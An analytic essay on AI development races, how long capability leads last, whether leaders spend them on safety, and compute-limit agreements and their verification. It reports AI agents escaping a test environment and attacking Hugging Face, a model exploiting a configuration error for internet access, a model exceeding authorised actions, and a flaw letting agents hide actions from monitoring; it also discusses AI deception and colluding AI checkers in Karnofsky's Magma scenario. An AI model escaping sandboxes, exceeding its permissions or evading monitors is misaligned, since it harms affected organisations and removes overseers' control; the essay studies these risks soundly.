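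A race can also reduce safety even if no developer cuts any precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assumes that developers use each generation of AI to help with safety research. If a race cuts the time between generations from 12 months to six, each generation has half as long to help before a more capable one replaces it. AI then reaches each level of capability after less safety research has been done. Fudenberg and Koh's model omits this effect because safety research in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

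### Safety work that backfires

Better safety methods can increase the danger if developers respond by taking larger risks. This is one result of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that must each decide whether to use a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. More powerful versions of the technology are more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

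Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most powerful version has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker version has a 5% chance. A state chooses the weaker one because it considers 30% too high. Researchers then reduce the danger of the powerful version to 15%. The state finds this acceptable and switches, which triples the risk of disaster. If the researchers had reduced the danger to 3%, the state would also have switched, but the risk would have fallen.

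This matters for the competitiveness requirement because a partial solution to alignment could intensify a race. Developers who were using design B, the weaker but safe system in the earlier example, might switch to design A once it seemed safe enough, and their rivals would then have to keep up with a more capable system. A large enough improvement in safety reduces the risk even after developers respond to it, so this effect is not an argument against safety research in general.

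In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller gap between the teams is always more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can wait, so the effect of a smaller gap varies. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version while it is behind, and the danger falls once it catches up.

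Competition does not always force developers to give up safety. The pressure to do so is strongest when they care a great deal about coming first, doubt that a disaster would hurt them, and expect their rivals to be careless. Nobody has measured these conditions well enough to say which model describes today's AI industry, so we should also look at what companies have done.

### What companies have promised to do about rivals

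In 2018 OpenAI published a promise meant to prevent a race. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it, Askell and colleagues report. In the terms of their model, the promise lowers the value of winning, because a company that expects to join the winner has less reason to beat it.

More recent policies leave room for the opposite response. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause may be changed or removed, because OpenAI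 was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic changed its policy in the same direction. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported the change. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits *s* = *D*/*e*, in which a developer with no lead takes no precautions.

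Both changes protect a company from being careful alone, the outcome that Askell and her co-authors call *b*. A clause like OpenAI's might even encourage restraint, since a rival might hold back a risky release for fear that others would respond by relaxing their safeguards. But if every company had such a clause, one release by the least cautious developer could allow all the others to loosen their rules. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

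These policies are good evidence that two leading companies expect competition to limit what they can do for safety, but weaker evidence that it does. A company may want flexibility that it never uses, and "our competitors would do it anyway" is a convenient excuse for a decision it wanted to make for other reasons.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did more for safety later that year than these clauses required. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The company said it paused one important part of this training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

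OpenAI also accepted a continuing cost for its new monitoring, which Constantin reports adds about 20% in computing power. This is twice the tax that Leike thought might drive customers to a cheaper model, but OpenAI may be able to absorb the cost instead of passing it on to them.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of the flaws had let agents move between systems and reach the live internet.

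Two other decisions kept systems from customers or slowed work on them. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders.

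These cases disprove the strongest version of the racing argument, that no company can hold back unless its rivals do too. OpenAI twice stopped valuable work without waiting for an agreement binding its rivals, although industry leaders were publicly discussing a joint slowdown by mid-September.

OpenAI suggests that its rivals gained from its pause. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), the company said in a proposal for shared safety limits, published at the end of November, that it had paused in September despite losing ground to competitors. This is the company's own assessment, in a document arguing that careful developers should not be at a commercial disadvantage. A measurement of how far rivals advanced because of the pause would be much better evidence, but it would be difficult to make, since nobody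 knows how well OpenAI would have done if it had not paused.

The pauses followed incidents that were already hurting OpenAI. Since July it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and further attacks could have driven away customers and led to legal trouble. In the models' terms, the careless developer was losing, and its losses were immediate and easy to trace, so the company's decision to stop is less surprising. It is harder to infer how a company would respond to a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, such as signs that an AI system might be deceiving its developers.

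A pause may also improve safety less than it appears to. In October, the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

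The most important limitation is that the pauses were short. Suppose a developer's systems improve by 10 points a year on the scale used earlier. An 11-day pause sets it back 0.3 points, which it might recover within weeks. If a precaution slows its progress by a fifth every year, it falls behind equally fast rivals by 2 points a year. After seven and a half years it is 15 points behind, the same gap as between design B and the best unsafe system. A leading company can accept the first loss and remain a leading company, but the pauses of 2026 do not show that it would accept the second, particularly once a less careful rival had overtaken it.

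## Can a lead over competitors pay for safety?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can take time for precautions without a less careful developer overtaking it, as long as the delay is shorter than its lead. If its closest rival needs four months to reach its present level, the developer can test its model for three months and still be a month ahead when it resumes. This is why the leader's safety rises with its lead in *Racing to the Precipice*, although the paper's model doesn't show how long a lead lasts.

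### Pausing and slowing down

Write *L* for the capability lead in months. A one-off delay of *T* months is affordable if *T* is less than *L*. A lasting precaution, such as human review of every important step, may instead slow the developer by a fraction *t*. The developer then loses *t* months of progress every month, and its lead is gone after

***L*/*t* months**

With a four-month lead, a developer that works 20% more slowly than its rival stays ahead for 20 months, and one that works at half speed stays ahead for 8. If it first pauses for a month, its lead shrinks to three months, and it can then work 20% more slowly for 15 months before the rival catches up. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September 2026 uses up about a tenth of a four-month lead.

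Losing first place matters less if a safe system can be somewhat behind and still be good enough. Design B in the earlier example was good enough as long as it stayed within 15 points of the best unsafe system. If rivals gain 10 points a year, that margin equals 18 months of progress. A developer that starts four months ahead and slows by 20% could then continue for (4 + 18)/0.2, or 110 months, before falling too far behind. Most of that time comes from the margin rather than the lead.

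The formula assumes that rivals progress steadily and do not copy the leader. If AI tools make a rival's research 50% faster, a leader that has stopped completely loses a four-month lead in less than three months.

### How large are current leads?

Public estimates compare models that companies have released. Many compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The four-month gap is slightly larger than the three months that the same research group, Epoch AI, reported in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for hacking and a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

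*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also measures hacking ability, in two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

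Other estimates measure the gap between China and the United States, which Epoch AI has tracked since 2023. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finds the Chinese model comparable to an American one from about six months earlier. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates the gap from dozens of tests.

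The last two columns treat each lag as if it were a developer's lead and apply *L*/*t*.

| Who trails whom | Estimate | Lag in months | Lasts at a 20% slowdown | Lasts at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, general ability | Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Open models behind closed ones, hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 | 20–35 | 8–14 |
| Open models behind closed ones, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 | 30–35 | 12–14 |
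| Open models behind closed ones, furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 | 35 | 14 |
| China behind the US, general ability | Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 (from 4 to 14) | 35 | 14 |
| GLM-5.2 behind the US, general ability | CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 | 30 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the US, general ability | CAISI, according to Digital Watch | About 8 | 40 | 16 |
| China's best models behind the US | 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | 6.5 | 32.5 | 13 |

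The lead of one American company over the next is much smaller than any of these figures. First place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI lost it to Google in November 2025, regained it in December, and lost it again on 19 February 2026. Google held it for two weeks, until an OpenAI model scored about one point higher. The uncertainty in each score spanned about ten points, so it is not clear that either company was really ahead.

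The time a developer has therefore depends on which rival it fears. A company worried about its closest American competitor has a lead of a few weeks, and a 20% slowdown would use that up in about eight months. If all American companies slowed down together, they would have a lead of perhaps six to eight months over China, but coordinating the slowdown would take an agreement or a law.

### Doubt about the size of a lead

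A leader that pauses for six months will stay ahead if its lead is eight months but fall behind if it is four. Current tests often can't distinguish an eight-month lead from a four-month one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in one set of programming tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

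CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 vary just as widely. The model matched the best American systems on competition mathematics, where nearly all of them score above 95%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 42%, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap better.

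The gap may also be changing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could soon trail by as much as nine months.

### Released models and internal models

A lag between released models can differ greatly from the lag between the models that companies have inside their laboratories. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model for *h* months before releasing it, and the rival keeps its own for *k* months. Then

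**internal lead = lag between releases + *h* − *k***

Suppose the leader releases its model four months before its rival does. If the leader tested for three months before release and the rival for one, the real lead is six months. If the leader released at once and the rival waited two months, the real lead is only two months. Outsiders rarely know these delays, *h* and *k*. OpenAI, for example, had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the release, and a comparison of released models would leave that model out.

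A measured lag is also the time a rival took to match earlier models, so it doesn't show how far the rival is behind the newest ones. GLM-5.2 matched models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### The Magma scenario

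Holden Karnofsky has described how an AI developer might use a lead over its competitors. In his scenario, a fictional company called Magma believes it can build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, within a year. It expects to have six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Magma has to balance the danger that its own AI is misaligned against the danger that it waits too long and someone else deploys a misaligned one.

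Magma uses its lead to take precautions. It limits what its systems can do, has AI systems check one another, and tests whether they will seize control of a simulated environment when given the chance. If the early systems seem safe enough, Magma uses them to align more powerful ones, improve computer security and advise on what to do next. Karnofsky expects even a several-month lead could allow huge amounts of automated safety research or, if that research fails, convincing demonstrations of danger.

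Karnofsky argues that even a small chance of being caught could make deception much less worthwhile for an AI. Among other criticisms of this plan, a published response objects that supervisors must also almost never punish honest behaviour. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and supervisors catch 10% of the deceptive answers but also punish 1% of the honest ones. They will punish 10 deceptive answers and 99 honest ones, so only about 9% of the punishments will be deserved. An AI trained on such mistakes may not learn to be honest.

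Limits on Magma's systems can also defeat their own purpose. The response suggests that making an AI 100 times less capable to make it twice as easy to understand might not be worthwhile, because the AI would be much less useful for safety research. Adding more systems to check one another also provides little protection if they work together against Magma.

Another objection is that the most careful developer may not end up with the safest system, since alignment depends partly on luck. Suppose Magma's methods have a 10% chance of producing a fully aligned AI, and a rival's have a 4% chance. Magma then runs a test that passes 90% of aligned systems and 20% of misaligned ones. Its system has a 73% chance of failing, and if it fails, the chance that it is aligned drops to about 1.4%. Magma would then do better to let the rival go first. Its lead would have given it time to discover this, but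 acting on the discovery would mean giving up the race it was winning.

The scenario also assumes a much larger lead than any company seems to have now. Magma's lead is at least six months, more than three times the seven weeks that a model typically holds first place. It is also unclear whether a few months would be enough. One critic of Anthropic guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be around 20% even if the company had a three-month lead, and substantially lower if it had a lead of two or three years and used it well. These are personal guesses, but they illustrate how a leader could pause without losing its lead and still not learn enough.

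### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American company called OpenBrain is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when researchers find signs that its newest model is working against them. In one of the story's two endings, the company races on and humans lose control. In the other, OpenBrain uses its whole lead to work on safety. Its overseers slow down, bring in outside researchers and take the model out of use. The company then goes back to an earlier model and builds safer successors that reason in readable English.

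OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. It pulls ahead again because the US government has given it most of its American competitors' computing power, raising its share of the world's total from about 20% to about 50%. The lead makes it possible to stop, but most of what follows depends on the extra computing power. The ending also needs the safety research to succeed within months, and a story cannot show how likely that is. AI 2027 does not present this ending as a recommendation.

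### Using a lead to build a larger one

Wei Dai's research-assistant plan is meant to turn a small lead into a larger one. Suppose the assistants double the leader's speed, and a rival four months behind builds equally good ones when it reaches the same point. In those four months, the leader does work that would have taken eight months at the old speed, so the gap in capability doubles. But the rival then works twice as fast too, so if it follows the same path, it needs only four months to reach the leader's current position and remains four months behind.

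The leader therefore gets more research out of its lead, but no more time. This helps with safety work that AI systems can do, such as running experiments, but much less with work that takes calendar time, such as persuading a government. To gain time, the leader needs an advantage that its rival will not have four months later. Wei Dai suggests that AI assistants could earn money for more computing power and researchers, which would give the leader such an advantage if the rival could not raise as much.

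### Copying and theft

Rivals copy the leader partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without distillation the US advantage in computing power would give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover roughly half of that by distilling American models. The estimate is second-hand and depends on an assumption about how computing power turns into capability, but it would explain why China is only about six months behind with a sixteenth of the computing power.

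Copying shrinks a lead but can also make it last longer, because a rival that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. If a fraction *c* of the rival's progress comes from copying and the leader slows down by a fraction *t*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*t*(1 − *c*)) months. With a 20% slowdown, a four-month lead lasts 40 months if the rival gets half its progress from copying, compared with 20 months if it copies nothing. The claim that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down is therefore weaker than it seems, at least while China depends on their models. A rival could still switch from copying to its own research.

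Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is more damaging because it gives a rival the leader's work at once. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an American model months before the decision to slow down. A developer that uses up its lead gradually is exposed to theft for longer. If the chance of a successful theft is 5% a month, the total chance is 19% over a four-month pause and 64% over a 20-month slowdown.

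Karnofsky thinks that good security could make stealing a model difficult and unreliable even for a government, and that a thief might also need the software and working methods around the model. If a rival needed several months to make use of a stolen model, the leader would keep some of its lead. Security also takes money and time, which uses up part of that lead.

### Will the leader spend it on safety?

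A lead is also useful for making money, attracting researchers and getting further ahead. Karnofsky, who supports careful AI companies, observes that until AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten humanity, there is nearly always an argument for moving as fast as possible now to stay relevant and do good later. Saving the lead for later can make sense because a month of safety research may be worth more once the most dangerous systems can be studied, but a company that always saves its lead will never use it for safety.

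National leads create the same temptation. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Someone else could treat the same lead as time for safety work. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

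Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that any lead will feel large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Many of their fears concern other Chinese advantages, such as engineers and electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If fears like these persist whatever the tests show, nobody will use even a wider lead for safety.

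Some of this reluctance is reasonable, since the estimates vary so much and a theft could suddenly erase a lead. Still, a leading developer that plans to use its lead for safety could say in advance how large the lead must be and what it would do with the time. Anthropic's policy is that it would no longer pause without a significant lead, but the policy doesn't define how many months count as significant.

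### Power in the hands of the leader

A lead large enough to allow years of caution would also give its owner great power over everyone else. In *AI 2027*, the small group that oversees OpenBrain ends up directing the most powerful AI in the world, and whether the group seizes power depends largely on its members' restraint. Amodei also names AI companies as a source of risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day.

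Rivals that expect this may attack the leader's project, as Katzke and Futerman warn, or drop their own precautions to catch up. A smaller lead would frighten rivals less but would also leave less time for safety. For example, a leader working 20% more slowly would use up an eight-month lead in 40 months, but a four-month lead in only 20.

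## Can agreements and regulation lower the required capability?

A developer that slows down alone may fall behind, but a rule that slows all developers equally lets each of them take more care without losing its place. Such a rule also lowers the required capability, because a safe system only has to keep up with the unsafe systems that somebody actually builds.

Let *u* be the capability of the best unsafe system that anyone builds outside the rule, in breach of it, or with its permission. If a safe system can be *m* points behind and still be good enough, then

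**required capability = *u* − *m***

Suppose the best unsafe system scores 100 and the margin is 15 points, as in earlier examples. A worldwide limit of 90 would lower the required capability from 85 to 75. If one developer ignored the limit and reached 100, the required capability would return to 85, however many others obeyed.

How far a rule lowers *u* therefore depends on who it leaves out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The table converts these estimates to the scale used here, assuming that everyone outside the agreement gains 10 points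 a year.

| Who stops at 100 | Best developer outside | Time until it reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | About 95 | About 6 months |
| The United States and China | About 80 | About 2 years |
| Every country | None | Until someone breaks the agreement |

Design B, the safe system that scores 85, stays within 15 points of its rivals for the same periods.

A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than this if its rivals depend on copying it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader. In this model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up after the leader stops.

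A rule can also target one kind of system instead of capability in general. Carlsmith mentions a global moratorium on autonomous general agents that would still allow more tool-like AI systems. Under such a moratorium, developers of safe tools would no longer lose customers to faster agents.

### How a compute limit wears away

Many proposals limit the computing power that developers use to train a model, because chips are easier to track than ideas. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run (FLOP). The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

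A fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a developer needs only 1/27 as many. An outsider with 1/27 of the leader's computing power could therefore reach today's frontier in three years without buying another chip. If algorithms improve by a factor of *r* each year and the outsider has a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power, the time it needs is

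**ln(1/*f*) / ln(*r*) years**

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and is very uncertain. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or a yearly improvement of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Outsider with 1/27 of the compute reaches today's frontier | Five years of normal progress takes, if training compute stops growing |
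|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 years | 17.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3 years | 11.8 years |
| 5.3-fold | 2 years | 9.5 years |

The last column assumes that training compute would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, and that algorithms would improve just as quickly if compute stopped growing. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. On these figures, freezing compute would at least roughly double the time available, but progress would continue.

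Averages can also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during an agreement could make a limit obsolete before anyone had time to revise it.

The problem is clearest with small groups of chips. MIRI's draft would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to complete a training run of 10²² operations and about four years to complete one of 10²⁴. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation models in about 54 days.

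In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the agency would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. After a little over four years, the limit would be below 10²², a level that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored today. Eventually it would apply to ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

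Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as chips. Their draft agreement would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of decentralised training methods, which could let developers train a large model without gathering the chips in one place. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit effective.

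### Catching a secret project

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate computing power, confirm that known chips are not running a large training job, and establish that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Under MIRI's draft, which concentrates on chips, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

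Research is harder to observe because it can happen in conversation or on a small computer. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring it through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

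Detection has to come early enough for other countries to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs 12 months to overtake everyone else, they have a 72% chance of finding it before then. If it needs only six months, the chance falls to 47%. To restore it to 72%, they would have to nearly double their monthly chance of discovery, to 19%.

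Gan argues that a pause gradually creates this problem even if nobody cheats. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that later breaks the agreement can advance faster. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and after two years the time the follower needs to catch a halted leader falls from 12 months to 5.74. The agreement is worth keeping for both countries only while the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs no more than either gains from cooperating. In the example, this stops being true 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

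Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan stresses that these numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Still, they give a reason to doubt long pauses that don't restrict chip production. One such proposal, Plan A of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. That 60-month pause is almost twice as long as the longest of these periods.

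The draft by Scher and colleagues is also vulnerable to a sudden breach because it leaves existing chips in place. They acknowledge that a country could use those chips to move quickly, whereas rebuilding the chip industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI.

The response to a breach matters too. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating resumes its own development, and this prospect makes cheating less attractive. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupt the offending project by other means if necessary. Restarting a race is a more believable threat than disruption, but carrying it out brings back the competition the agreement was supposed to end. Disrupting the project avoids this but risks war.

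### Slowing down without stopping

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about slowing AI development rather than halting it. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

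They argue, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. What a rule has to do depends on whether that description is right. In a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, good verification may be enough, since neither side gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma version of their example, a developer gains 2 by cheating, so the expected penalty must exceed 2. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty itself must exceed 4.

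Amodei proposed a more detailed plan two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it follows its stated safety practices during training as well as before release. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where current law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

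Evaluators can make companies' promises believable, but they lower the required capability, *u*, only if the companies have promised some restraint. A limit on companies in democratic countries would lower *u* to whatever level unsafe Chinese systems had reached. Only an agreement that includes China could lower it further.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. The United States is perhaps six to eight months ahead of China, so a delay that long would use up the whole lead unless something else held China back. In Gan's model, even a leader that stops completely has only 12 months. Amodei's other demands are therefore important to his plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter restrictions on chips for China, better protection against model theft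 and measures against unauthorised distillation. A two-year delay would probably require either great success with these measures or China's cooperation.

A badly designed national rule could increase the danger worldwide. Gan considers a monthly ceiling on risk and a required lag in the models that companies use for their own research. Each lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe, but raises the worldwide chance of one if the follower keeps racing. This is because both rules delay the leader mainly in the last stage, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Requiring a minimum share of compute to go to uses other than capability research spreads the delay more evenly.

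AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends minimums for how companies allocate compute, which the government would adjust as it measured capabilities. It suggests measuring capabilities with an index such as Epoch AI's, keeping some tests private to make cheating harder, and letting third parties evaluate unreleased models. Another option is a cap on the capability of the AI systems that companies use to automate their research, which could rise over time.

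*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Only the last two restrict progress directly. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

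thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts that the auditing would have any teeth. A company that wanted to game its risk report could probably do so. Companies have also given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, thezvi writes, because full access is expensive and exposes intellectual property. If evaluators can't see everything an employee sees, rivals have less reason to believe that a company is keeping its word. thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since the fear of authoritarian states would no longer be a reason to oppose it.

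### What binds developers now

Current laws mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act sets no ceiling on capability, but the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is much weaker over a model used only inside an American laboratory than over one on the European market.

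California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can evidently satisfy a disclosure law with a document other than the one that guides its decisions.

Export controls have had more immediate effects. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with them. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These cases show that the US government can keep a powerful model from customers at short notice. But a company that cannot sell a finished model may still use it to build the next one.

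The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord may help people find out what companies are doing, but a company can build a more capable system without breaking it.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Does it limit capability? |
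|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | It sets no fixed limit, but the Commission can act against a particular model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, the latter from January 2027 | No, they require disclosure and incident reports |
| US export controls | Yes | They restrict access to chips and sometimes to models |
| White House accord | No | No, it covers internal controls and audits |
| US–China AI dialogue | No | No, it covers testing practices and warnings |

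International talks have not yet produced a limit either. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

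Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state-run Global Times reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. That report needs confirmation, and an agreement to establish guardrails is not yet a limit that inspectors could check.

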